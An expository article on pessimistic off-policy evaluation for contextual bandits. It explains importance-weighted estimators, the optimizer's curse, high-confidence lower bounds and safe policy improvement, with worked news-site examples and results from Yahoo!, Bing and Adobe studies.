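# Pessimistic off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits: choosing policies by their worst-case bounds

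## Choosing a policy from logged data

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, takes one action and sees only that action's outcome. News sites, advertising exchanges and hospitals hold large records of such decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses the records from one decision rule to estimate how another rule would have performed. The pessimistic version replaces this estimate with a lower bound, a level that the new rule's performance is unlikely to fall below. The analyst then uses the bound to select or train rules.

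In 2009, the Yahoo! front page highlighted one story at a time from a pool of about 20 that human editors kept fresh. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the choice of story as a contextual bandit in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. The context x is what the site knows about the visitor and the articles, and the actions a are the available articles. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click rate. For each visit, the log records the visitor's features, the article displayed and whether the visitor clicked. It doesn't show what the visitor would have done with the other articles.

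A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a probability π(a|x) to each action a in each context x. The behaviour policy, π0, is the one that was running when the log was recorded. A target policy is one to be evaluated from the log without having been run. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, score outcomes as costs c between −1 and 0, so a click has a cost of −1. The risk R(π) is the average cost per visit under π, and the value of π is minus its risk. A policy that earns clicks on 58 per cent of visits has value 0.58 and risk −0.58.

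Sakhi and colleagues separate three tasks. Evaluation estimates the risk of one given policy. Selection picks the best policy from a finite list, such as five ranking rules an engineering team has already built. Learning searches a large or infinite class of policies, such as those defined by every setting of a neural network's weights.

The obvious alternative to using logged data is to try each candidate policy on live visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) argue in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that live tests take substantial engineering work, can annoy readers, and produce comparisons that are hard to repeat because online click rates drift so much. Running the site produces logs anyway.

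### Reweighting the log

Averaging the logged costs measures π0, because π0 decided which articles appear in the log and how often. Correcting for this takes two lines. Write c(x,a) for the mean cost of action a in context x, and E for the average over visitors:

R(π) = E [ Σₐ π(a|x) · c(x,a) ]

R(π) = E [ Σₐ π0(a|x) · w(x,a) · c(x,a) ], where w(x,a) = π(a|x) / π0(a|x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by π0(a|x), but it turns the risk of π into an average over actions that π0 takes, with each cost multiplied by the importance weight w. Replacing that expectation with the average over the n logged rounds gives inverse propensity scoring, or IPS:

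R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ,aᵢ) · cᵢ

If π would show an article three times as often as π0 did, each logged showing of it counts three times. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace the estimator back at least to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

IPS is unbiased, meaning that the average of R̂(π) over all the logs π0 might have produced equals R(π). The proof is the same two lines in reverse, and it requires π0(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is, a condition Agarwal and Kakade call coverage. Without coverage, the division is undefined and the missing action never enters the sum. No other estimator avoids this problem in general. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, an error of order ε is unavoidable.

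The method works well in practice when the log has good coverage. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles to one slice of its visitors and logged about 40 million events. Li and colleagues used only this random log to estimate the click rate of a policy that was serving a separate slice of traffic over the same days. They kept only the events where the random article matched the one the policy would have shown. The offline estimate was very close to the online click rate every day. This matching discards much of the data, since with K articles only one event in K matches, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that a uniformly random policy would be unacceptable in many applications.

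When π0 is far from uniform, the trouble moves into the variance. Let σ²(x,a) be the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and v(x,a) its mean. Agarwal and Kakade show that the variance of the IPS estimate is

(1/n) · { E[ w² σ² ] + Var[ w v ] }

with both terms taken over the actions of π0. The weights enter squared. Sakhi and colleagues describe the variance as growing roughly linearly in the weights, which sounds like a contradiction and is not one. An action with weight 100 adds 100² to the first sum whenever it occurs, but if π always takes it then π0 takes it only one time in a hundred, so its average contribution is 100. Either way the accuracy of the estimate depends on how π0 spread its choices. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the resulting dilemma for whoever designs π0: concentrating on high-reward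 actions lowers the variance, at the risk of gathering no information on actions that a later policy may want.

Two refinements are common in the literature. The self-normalised estimator divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of n, which introduces a small bias but keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) builds on this estimator. The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted model's prediction of each reward and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors.

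### A log of 1,000 visits

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a site has three articles and no information about its visitors, so there is a single context. Its behaviour policy π0 shows article A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01. After 1,000 visits, the site wants to choose among three policies: always show A, always show B and always show C. The last two columns use the true click rates, which the site does not know.

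| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Importance weight | IPS estimate of value | True click rate | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| B | 90 | 54 | 11.1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.078 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

IPS ranks "always C" first, although C is the worst article. π0 averaged 0.511 clicks per visit in the log, so the site would expect switching to C to increase clicks by more than a third. Switching would actually reduce them by about a fifth, since the true value of π0 is 0.506 and that of C is 0.40. The best available choice was B, and the regret, the gap in value between the best policy and the chosen one, is 0.18.

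This result can happen by chance even when every IPS assumption holds, as it does here: coverage is complete, the probabilities are exact and the estimator is unbiased. Each click on C raises its estimate by 0.1, compared with about 0.001 for A. At C's true click rate, π0 would collect four clicks on C in 1,000 visits on average, but about one log in nine would contain seven or more.

The refinements do not help either. The weights for "always C" add up to exactly 1,000, so the self-normalised estimate is again 0.70. A doubly robust estimator whose model predicts each article's observed click rate also returns 0.70, because the model's predictions already include the lucky clicks, leaving no average error to correct. The standard error distinguishes C from A, but a ranking by point estimates ignores it.

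### Which way the errors should fall

Papers that minimise cost, such as that of Sakhi and colleagues, use an upper bound on risk, which is a number U(π) computed from the log such that R(π) ≤ U(π). Papers that maximise reward, such as that of Kuzborskij and colleagues, use a lower bound on value. The two bounds are equivalent because value is the negative of risk. For example, if value is the click rate, an upper bound of −0.45 on risk means an average of at least 45 clicks per 100 visits. An upper bound that holds with high probability is a guaranteed risk, and pessimism means choosing the policy with the lowest guaranteed risk.

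An upper bound on value is an optimistic estimate, which can be useful online. The online algorithm of Li and colleagues shows the article with the highest upper confidence bound on its click rate. In the example, that rule would favour C, which is sensible because a few hundred more showings would reveal C's true rate and the algorithm would switch away from C. A policy chosen from a fixed log gets no such correction before it goes live.

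The range [−1, 0] for costs matters because it determines how IPS treats articles that π0 never showed. If π sometimes shows such an article, the article contributes nothing to the IPS sum, which amounts to giving it a cost of zero, the worst possible. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that when coverage fails, IPS understates the value of π by exactly the expected reward on the actions that π0 never takes. If rewards cannot be negative, this error can only lower the estimate.

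Capping large weights, known as clipping, also lowers value estimates. It replaces w with the smaller of w and a constant M, which reduces the credit for a click when w exceeds M. With M = 20, the weight on article C drops from 100 to 20 and its estimated value from 0.70 to 0.14, while those for A and B stay the same. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) get the same effect by setting a floor on the probabilities in the denominator, which they describe as "underestimate, but don't overestimate". The underestimate can be large. On an advertising log with about 880,000 ads, raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered their estimate for a policy that picks at random among the ads seen on a page from 0.0154 to 0.0111 clicks per view.

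The property holds only on average over logs. It rules out a systematic overestimate, but the estimate from a single log can still be too high, as it was for C. Accounting for that error requires a margin for chance in addition to the estimate.

The bias becomes dangerous under the opposite sign convention, where outcomes are penalties scored as rewards between −1 and 0. An unseen action still counts as zero, which is now the best possible result. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60 per cent of its probability on unseen actions, each with a true reward of −1, IPS leaves out that −0.6 and values the policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. No amount of further data from π0 changes this. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) describe the extreme case, in which a policy that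 avoids every logged action gets a perfect score. To prevent this, they first subtract the largest possible cost from each cost, then divide by the width of the range. A site that logs complaints as 1 and silence as 0 would then score a complaint as 0 and silence as −1, so IPS would treat an unseen action as if it always led to a complaint.

### The optimiser's curse

The failure with article C is an example of a general effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose values were overestimated as well as options that are good. If three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation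 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2. The expected shortfall is smaller when the true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of their simulated figures but not this pattern. In other fields, the effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, or post-decision surprise (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*).

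Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, state the effect for logged data as a pair of inequalities. Let π* be the best candidate, π̂ the one with the highest estimate, V the true value and V̂ an unbiased estimate of it. Then

E[ V̂(π̂) ] ≥ V(π*) ≥ E[ V(π̂) ]

The left side holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for π*, which is right on average. The right side holds because no candidate is better than π*. If the news site could collect its 1,000-visit log many times, the highest of its three estimates would average about 0.61. The best policy is worth 0.58, and the policies the site picked would be worth about 0.54 on average. The curse therefore makes the site overestimate the policy it picks and sometimes pick a worse one. Subtracting a fixed amount from the highest estimate corrects the overestimate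 but doesn't change which policy the site picks.

The optimizer's curse is severe in off-policy selection because the estimates' errors are so unequal. Every option is equally noisy in Smith and Winkler's simplest setting, but here the policies furthest from π0 have the largest weights and the noisiest estimates. A search for the highest estimate therefore tends to favour the policies about which the log holds the least information.

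Saito and Nomura observed this in simulation. They trained policies on 1,000 logged rounds, scored them by IPS on another 1,000, and used a standard search program to try 1,000 configurations for the highest score. The score rose throughout the search. With a moderately good behaviour policy, however, the true value of the selected policy did not improve. When the behaviour policy π0 was already close to optimal, the search started from π0 and ended on a significantly worse policy. Random search raised the score less but found better policies in that setting.

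The usual defence against the winner's curse is to hold data back. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) stress in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that IPS is unbiased only for a policy that is statistically independent of the log used to evaluate it. Fitting the policy on one half of the log and evaluating it only once on the other half restores that independence. Saito and Nomura split their data, but the curse returned because their search used the second half a thousand times. Even with a clean split, the evaluation comes too late to improve the choice. The news site would learn that C was a mistake only after using half the log to choose it.

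Splitting the data helps even less when the evaluation uses a fitted model to fill in missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of a refugee placement problem in which no policy could beat random assignment, and model-based evaluation still produced estimates of employment gains of around 60 per cent. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they collected from *Management Science*, all but two relied on that kind of evaluation. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports that doubly robust estimates also overstate the deployed value of a policy learned on the same data. Refitting only the reward model on separate folds does not correct this, because the frozen policy has already selected people whose outcomes were good by chance.

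Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards a prior expectation, and shrinks noisier estimates more. Pessimism also penalizes each policy for the uncertainty in its estimate, but it uses a confidence bound and needs no prior over rewards. Researchers proved around 2020 that pessimism limits regret.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

A guaranteed risk comes with a failure rate δ, often 0.05, meaning that R(π) ≤ U(π) with probability at least 1 − δ. As Swaminathan and Joachims state in their theorem, this probability is over the contexts that arrived and the actions that π0 drew. The risk R(π) is a fixed number. If π0 could collect a hundred separate logs and the site computed a bound from each with δ = 0.05, on average no more than five of the bounds would fall below R(π). The site has only one log and cannot tell whether its bound is one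 of those that failed. δ also does not limit how far below R(π) a failed bound can be. Finally, R(π) is the risk for the period of the log. Agarwal and Kakade describe off-policy evaluation as the question of what would have happened had π been running then, and the answer predicts the future only if visitors and articles keep behaving as they did.

A lower bound's guarantee applies in full only to a policy fixed in advance. Comparing several policies and choosing the one with the highest bound weakens it, because the optimiser's curse affects bounds as well as estimates. Suppose a team computes bounds for 20 policies, and each bound has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its policy's true value. If these errors were independent, at least one would occur in 64 per cent of logs. Such an error moves a policy up the ranking, so the top-ranked policy is more likely than the others to have one.

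The standard fix uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of m bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Computing each bound at level δ/m makes that sum δ, so all m bounds, including the chosen policy's, hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds don't need to be independent, so this works even though they all come from the same log. For the news site's three policies and δ = 0.05, each bound gets a failure rate of about 0.017. The count m must include every policy the team looked at, even those it rejected early.

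The price is modest because m enters through a logarithm. In the simplest bound that Agarwal and Kakade give, the margin around the IPS estimate of each of m policies is

w_max · √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

where w_max is the largest importance weight. With δ = 0.05, going from one policy to three widens the margin by 14 per cent, and going to a thousand widens it by 70 per cent. The largest weight does far more damage: it multiplies the whole margin, and for "always C" it is 90 times what it is for "always A". Counting also stops working once the candidates are all the settings of a neural network, because m is then infinite. Swaminathan and Joachims replaced the count with a measure of how many meaningfully different policies the class contains.

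## Confidence bounds as a test before deployment, 2013–2015

Before changing how it places ads, a company usually tests the change on some of its users for a couple of months. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, looked for a cheaper method at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An ad appears in a prominent "mainline" position on Bing's results page only if its score clears a minimum, called the reserve. The team wanted to predict how clicks and revenue would change if Bing raised or lowered every reserve.

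For five weeks, Bing applied a random multiplier to the reserves on each page in part of its traffic. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95 per cent of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The log covered 22 million pages. The action is the multiplier, and a policy is a probability distribution over multipliers. A page's importance weight is therefore the density of its multiplier under the target policy divided by the density of the same multiplier under π0.

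### Too little data or too little exploration

A target policy that favours multipliers π0 rarely drew will give a few pages very large weights. Bottou and colleagues clip these weights more severely than in the news site example: a page whose weight exceeds M counts as zero instead of counting M times. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the value of the target policy splits into two parts:

V(π) = V_M(π) + gap, where 0 ≤ gap ≤ r_max · (1 − W_M)

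V_M(π) is the part of the value that comes from actions with weights below M, and W_M is the average weight after clipping. Unclipped weights average 1 when the log covers every action π can take, so the shortfall 1 − W_M is the probability that π takes an action the log covers poorly or not at all.

Each part has its own interval. The outer interval is the margin for chance around the estimate of V_M(π), and it narrows as more data of the same kind is logged. The inner interval runs from V_M(π) to V_M(π) + r_max · (1 − W_M) and reflects unexplored actions, so narrowing it requires a different experiment.

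In the news site's log, with M = 20, every showing of article B keeps its weight of 11.1 and the weights for "always B" average exactly 1, so the inner interval has no width. The only uncertainty about B is sampling error, which a longer log would reduce. Every showing of C, by contrast, has a weight of 100 and is dropped, so W_M is zero and the inner interval for "always C" runs from 0 to 1. While M stays at 20, more data from π0 will not narrow that interval, and the site would have to show C more often.

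At Bing, the inner intervals widened sharply when the proposed reserves fell outside the range covered by the random multipliers. To check the estimates, the team lowered reserves by about 18 per cent on a second slice of traffic. The measured ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the predictions. The randomised traffic had slightly more mainline ads than ordinary traffic, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

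Bottou and colleagues narrowed the inner intervals further without collecting more data. Users see the ads on a page but not the reserve behind them, and many different reserves produce the same page. The team therefore replaced the density of the exact multiplier with the probability of the displayed set of ads, which let them evaluate a wider range of reserves from the same log.

They also used the lower end of the inner interval to tune the system. They proposed choosing the setting with the highest estimate of V_M(π) to avoid settings the log barely covers. Because the search compares many settings, their guarantee for the chosen setting uses bounds that hold for all settings at once.

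Bottou and colleagues still took one shortcut by setting M to the fifth-largest weight in the log. This worked consistently in practice, but they acknowledged that the theory requires choosing M before seeing the data.

### A lower bound for sequences of decisions

Working independently, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh derived a lower bound that avoids this shortcut and published it in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They studied sequences of decisions, such as which ads to show a returning visitor, where today's ad can affect what the visitor does next week. The record of one sequence is a trajectory, and its return is the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return. A contextual bandit is the one-step case, in which actions have no effect on later contexts.

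The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights at its T steps, which gives the weighted return

X = return · Πₜ π(aₜ|xₜ) / π0(aₜ|xₜ)

The average of X over the log is the IPS estimate. The product can be enormous even when each factor is modest: a ratio of 3 at each of 20 steps multiplies to about 3.5 billion. Thomas and colleagues illustrated the problem with mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain speed for another. With T = 20, the largest weighted return that could occur was over a billion. The largest in 100,000 simulated trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. They computed 95 per cent lower bounds from these trajectories in four ways:

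| Bound | What widens its margin | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible X, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample variance, and largest possible X divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed X | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Sample variance, and a threshold c divided by n | 0.154 |

Since returns cannot be negative, the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds are useless here. The new bound fixes the problem in two steps. It replaces every X above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the truncated returns is also a lower bound on the value of π. The truncated returns all lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies with c in place of the largest possible X:

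V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ min(Xᵢ, c) − margin(c, n, δ)

With c = 100 and 100,000 trajectories, the part of the margin that depends on the range is about 0.009, compared with about 130,000 without truncation. The theorem also allows a different threshold for each trajectory and trajectories from several behaviour policies, whereas Anderson's bound requires a single behaviour policy.

A high threshold c widens the margin, but setting it too low cuts off too much of the return. In mountain car the best value was around 100. The proof requires c not to depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose c on one-twentieth of the trajectories and computed the bound on the rest. For each possible c, they used the mean and variance of this small sample to predict the bound that the remaining trajectories would give, then chose the value with the highest predicted bound.

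In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) compared this bound with that of Bottou and colleagues on a gridworld, a small grid maze. His bound was tighter in every test, although it is exact and theirs is approximate. He thought the better choice of threshold was the likely reason, but truncating large values instead of discarding them may also have helped.

The main experiment in the evaluation paper concerned digital marketing. Adobe, where the research took place, trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 20 steps, the policy used 31 features to choose between two groups of ads for a visitor. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. A reinforcement learning algorithm had proposed a new policy that averaged about 0.086, or 12 per cent more.

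With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95 per cent lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the existing policy's value. Thomas and colleagues noted that this guaranteed gain might be too small to justify switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5 per cent. They then ran the new policy in the simulator for another million trajectories, which raised the bound to about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a misplaced decimal point). The Hoeffding bound never rose above −22.

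The company's site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could realistically collect 2 million trajectories, but smaller sites would struggle to do so. The dissertation reports a less demanding case from another company, with 10 steps instead of 20 and an improved estimator. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447 clicks per visit, which was below its true value of 0.00496 but above the existing policy's 0.00432.

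### Choosing by a bound and certifying an improvement

Pessimism chooses the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on its value, which limits regret relative to the best candidate. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) calls this the standard strategy for selection. Certifying an improvement instead requires the candidate's lower bound to exceed the value of the incumbent, the policy now running.

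Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound and applying a certification test can lead to different decisions. For the news site's three candidates, the simple bound from Agarwal and Kakade with δ = 0.05 is about 0.45 for "always A", 0.06 for "always B" and below zero for "always C". Choosing by the bound selects "always A". This avoids the mistake with C but makes the site slightly worse, because "always A" has a true value of 0.50 and the incumbent's is 0.506. A certification test would have prevented the switch, because 0.45 is well below the incumbent's value.

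Adding the incumbent to the list helps here. All its weights are 1, so its bound is about 0.46, and the site would keep it. However, this still isn't a certificate. The site would choose another candidate with a lower bound of 0.47 over the incumbent, yet that candidate's true value could be 0.48.

The incumbent's exact value is also unknown, so the candidate's lower bound has to exceed the incumbent's upper bound, with δ divided between the two. On the site's log of 1,000 visits, the Hoeffding upper bound for the incumbent is about 0.55, so a candidate would need a lower bound above that. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues instead compare the candidate's lower bound with an estimate of the incumbent's value. Ignoring the error in that estimate matters little when the incumbent's log is very large, but more when the certified gain is as small as the one from 0.0765 to 0.077.

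Comparing two policies by their separate intervals can waste information, because the same busy or quiet hours affect both. At Bing, daily swings in clicks were much larger than the difference between two versions of the ad system. Bottou and colleagues therefore computed an interval for the difference in value itself, after subtracting a prediction based on factors that neither policy affects, such as the time of day. The resulting intervals were substantially narrower.

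### Proposing a candidate and testing it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) combines the search for a better policy with the certificate. The user chooses a performance floor and a failure rate δ. Setting the floor at the incumbent's value protects against getting worse, and a higher floor demands a gain large enough to pay for the switch. The procedure has three steps:

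1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to pick one candidate. For each policy considered, predict the lower bound that the test set would give. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the floor, take the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, take the policy with the highest predicted bound.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set. If it reaches the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

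The candidate policy is fixed before the test set is used, so the bound's guarantee holds regardless of how the search worked. A poor search only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test.

Such failures were common with small logs, because the search found policies that looked excellent on the training set by chance. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues mixed each candidate with the initial policy. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the two policies have equal weight, the mixture must take that action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They chose the degree of mixing by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and scoring on the rest.

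Testing only one candidate limits the risk of accepting a bad policy, even when the test set is four times as large as the training set. The union bound applies to held-out data too, so two tests at level δ can accept a bad policy with probability up to 2δ.

How quickly the certificate weakens depends on what the team learns from each test. If the team learns only that a candidate failed, and stops once one passes, testing each of k candidates at level δ/k keeps the overall probability of error within δ. If it also sees how far each candidate fell short and revises the next one to score better on the same data, it is training on the test set, and dividing δ by k no longer guarantees that limit. Thomas left open whether testing several candidates at δ/k would work better in practice than testing one at δ.

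Because the procedure can return no new policy, the guarantee limits the probability that it returns a bad one. It does not mean that a returned policy is good with probability 1 − δ. Suppose a hundred companies use the procedure with δ = 0.05 and none has an available policy that reaches its floor. On average, up to five companies could still receive a new policy, and all of those policies would be bad. Thomas makes this point in his dissertation, where he renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied guaranteed improvement.

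Kakade and Langford's 2002 algorithm, conservative policy iteration, is guaranteed with high probability to improve a policy that is far enough from optimal. Thomas found that in the gridworld it would need more trajectories to change the policy once than his method needed to get close to the best policy.

### Repeating the procedure

A company can run the procedure again as new data arrive. Thomas and colleagues called their repeated version Daedalus. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, runs the one with the highest estimated value, and divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets. It then proposes and tests another candidate. Whenever a new policy joins the list, Daedalus empties the test set, because those trajectories have now influenced which policy runs next and therefore the data used to choose later candidates.

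The failure rate δ applies to each round. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy can reach kδ, so with ten rounds at δ = 0.05 it can reach 50 per cent. The conference paper gave this limit as 2δ, and the dissertation corrected it. Later work on betting, covered below, produced bounds that stay valid however often an analyst checks them.

Thomas and colleagues recommended a variant, Daedalus2, that never discards its test data. Its test sets keep growing, so it can certify improvements sooner. But it also evaluates later candidates partly on old test data that influenced them, so the guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. The researchers expected this bias to be much smaller than the safety margin already built into the bound.

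With δ = 0.05 and the floor at the initial policy's estimated value, Daedalus2 accepted no bad policies in the gridworld or in a digital marketing simulation, though the marketing result comes from only ten runs. In mountain car, it accepted them less than 0.6 per cent of the time, below the 5 per cent allowed. Repeating the procedure also improved policies faster, because each better policy produced data that were more informative about still better ones. After 200 mountain car trajectories, the versions using approximate bounds reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round on the same amount of data.

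### Exact and approximate bounds

Error rates this far below 5 per cent also mean that the bounds are wider than necessary. An exact bound must hold for every distribution of returns that fits its assumptions, including very unfavourable ones. Thomas and colleagues tested two approximate alternatives. A t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap resamples the log 2,000 times and sets the bound from the spread of the resampled averages, correcting for bias and skew.

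Suppose the news site wants to certify that "always B", worth 0.58, beats an incumbent known to be worth 0.506. If the estimate for "always B" equals its true value, the Hoeffding lower bound exceeds 0.506 at 95 per cent confidence after about 34,000 visits. The empirical Bernstein bound does so after about 11,000, and a normal approximation after about 3,000.

The methods ranked in the same order on the mountain car task. With the exact bound, the policy never changed at 50 trajectories and first improved at 900, or at 400 with cross-validation. In the repeated procedure, the bootstrap certified improvements after as few as 50 trajectories.

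To measure the errors of the approximations, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution, which is skewed towards high values, and computed 95 per cent lower bounds on its mean. The exact bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. With small samples, the t-test erred less often than the allowed 5 per cent, because a few large values raise the average and the sample variance together, so the margin is widest when the average is too high. Its error rate approached 5 per cent as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to that level at all sample sizes, although it was slightly above 5 per cent in the dissertation's larger simulation.

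This test was probably too easy. The largest of 100,000 draws from that gamma distribution would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. Thomas also defended the bootstrap by pointing to its wide use in medical research, but medical measurements rarely vary that much.

The dissertation found a more serious problem when it combined the bootstrap with a self-normalised estimator. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects the behaviour policy. The estimate moves towards the target policy's value only as the log grows. In gridworld tests with short logs and a target policy worse than the behaviour policy, the bounds exceeded the target policy's value much more than 5 per cent of the time, but they seldom exceeded the behaviour policy's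 value too. Using the bounds only to decide whether a candidate beats the current policy would therefore rarely lead to a wrong switch, but treating them as a minimum level of performance could be badly misleading.

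## Penalising uncertain estimates during training, 2015–2023

A test before deployment can stop a bad policy, but by then the company has used its data on a candidate it can't deploy. Swaminathan and Joachims moved the margin for chance into the training objective, so that training disfavours policies with unreliable estimates. They called this principle counterfactual risk minimization. Earlier methods mostly scored a short list of candidates individually, while theirs uses gradient descent to search infinite classes of policies. It relies on a general statistical bound published six years earlier.

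### The empirical Bernstein bound

The simple bound from Agarwal and Kakade sets its margin by the largest importance weight, however steady the weighted rewards turn out to be. Bennett's inequality gives a narrower margin when the variance is small, but it needs the true variance, which nobody observes. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put the sample variance s² in its place. For a list of m policies whose weighted rewards lie between 0 and w_max, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list satisfies

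V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √( 2 s² L / n ) − 7 w_max L / ( 3(n − 1) ), where L = ln(2m/δ)

V̂(π) is the IPS estimate of value. The variance term is the estimate's standard error multiplied by √(2L), and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The range term accounts for large rewards so rare that the log may contain none of them, in which case s² is too small. It shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but grows with the largest weight. L includes the correction for the union bound.

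The constant is 7/3, rather than the 1/3 in Bennett's inequality, because the variance has to be estimated. For rewards between 0 and 1, Bennett's inequality has a range term of L/(3n). Maurer and Pontil proved that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than √(2L/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ/2. Substituting the sample value into Bennett's variance term therefore adds at most 2L/(n − 1), and 2 plus 1/3 is 7/3. Bennett's inequality also fails with probability at most δ/2, so the total failure probability is at most δ.

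For the news site's log of 1,000 visits, with δ = 0.05 shared among three policies, L is 4.79 and the bounds are as follows.

| Policy | IPS estimate | Variance term | Range term | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.43 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.246 | 0.124 | 0.23 |
| Always C | 0.70 | 0.816 | 1.118 | −1.23 |

Choosing by the bound selects A, although B is the best policy. The regret is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for C, which the point estimates select. The new bound is much higher for B than the simple bound of 0.06, and slightly lower for A than the simple bound of 0.45. A's weighted rewards vary almost as much as their range permits, so the variance term cannot tighten A's bound. If the observed click rates matched the true ones, the rule would switch from A to B after about 8,000 visits.

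Maurer and Pontil also proposed learning by minimising such bounds, and they raised an obvious objection. If two options have the same average loss in the sample, the true average of the one with higher variance is as likely to be lower than its sample average as higher. They answered that, with the penalty, the bound on regret depends only on the variance of the best option. Suppose one option always has a loss of 1/2 and another is a coin flip with a slightly higher average loss. Choosing the option with the lowest sample average sometimes selects the coin flip, and the guaranteed bound on regret then falls no faster than 1/√n. With the penalty, it falls as 1/n. In a simulation with 500 options and 10,000 random problems, the penalty helped consistently, though the gain was small next to the best option's loss of about 1/4.

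The method does worse than plain averaging when the better options have larger variances. In a log of decisions, much of the variance comes from how seldom π0 took an action, which may have little to do with how good the action is. For example, B is better than A, but its weighted rewards have about 20 times the variance because π0 showed it a tenth as often. Maurer and Pontil thought it "a somewhat unnatural situation" for better options to have larger variances, and it may be in ordinary prediction problems.

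### Counterfactual risk minimization

Swaminathan and Joachims extended the bound to infinite policy classes and clipped weights. Let R̂_M(π) be the IPS estimate of risk with weights capped at M, and let s² now be the sample variance of the clipped, weighted costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, all policies in the class satisfy

R(π) ≤ R̂_M(π) + √( 18 s² Q / n ) + 15 M Q / (n − 1), where Q = ln(10 N / δ)

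The covering number N replaces the count m. It is the number of policies needed so that, on any log of 2n rounds, every policy in the class produces nearly the same clipped costs as one of them. A class with infinitely many parameter settings can still have a finite N, because tiny changes to the parameters barely change the costs.

The proof first rescales the weighted costs, which lie between −M and 0, to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by M and adding 1. It then applies Maurer and Pontil's theorem for infinite classes and multiplies by M to return the result to the original scale. Finally, clipping never lowers the risk when costs are negative, so an upper bound on the clipped risk also holds for the true risk.

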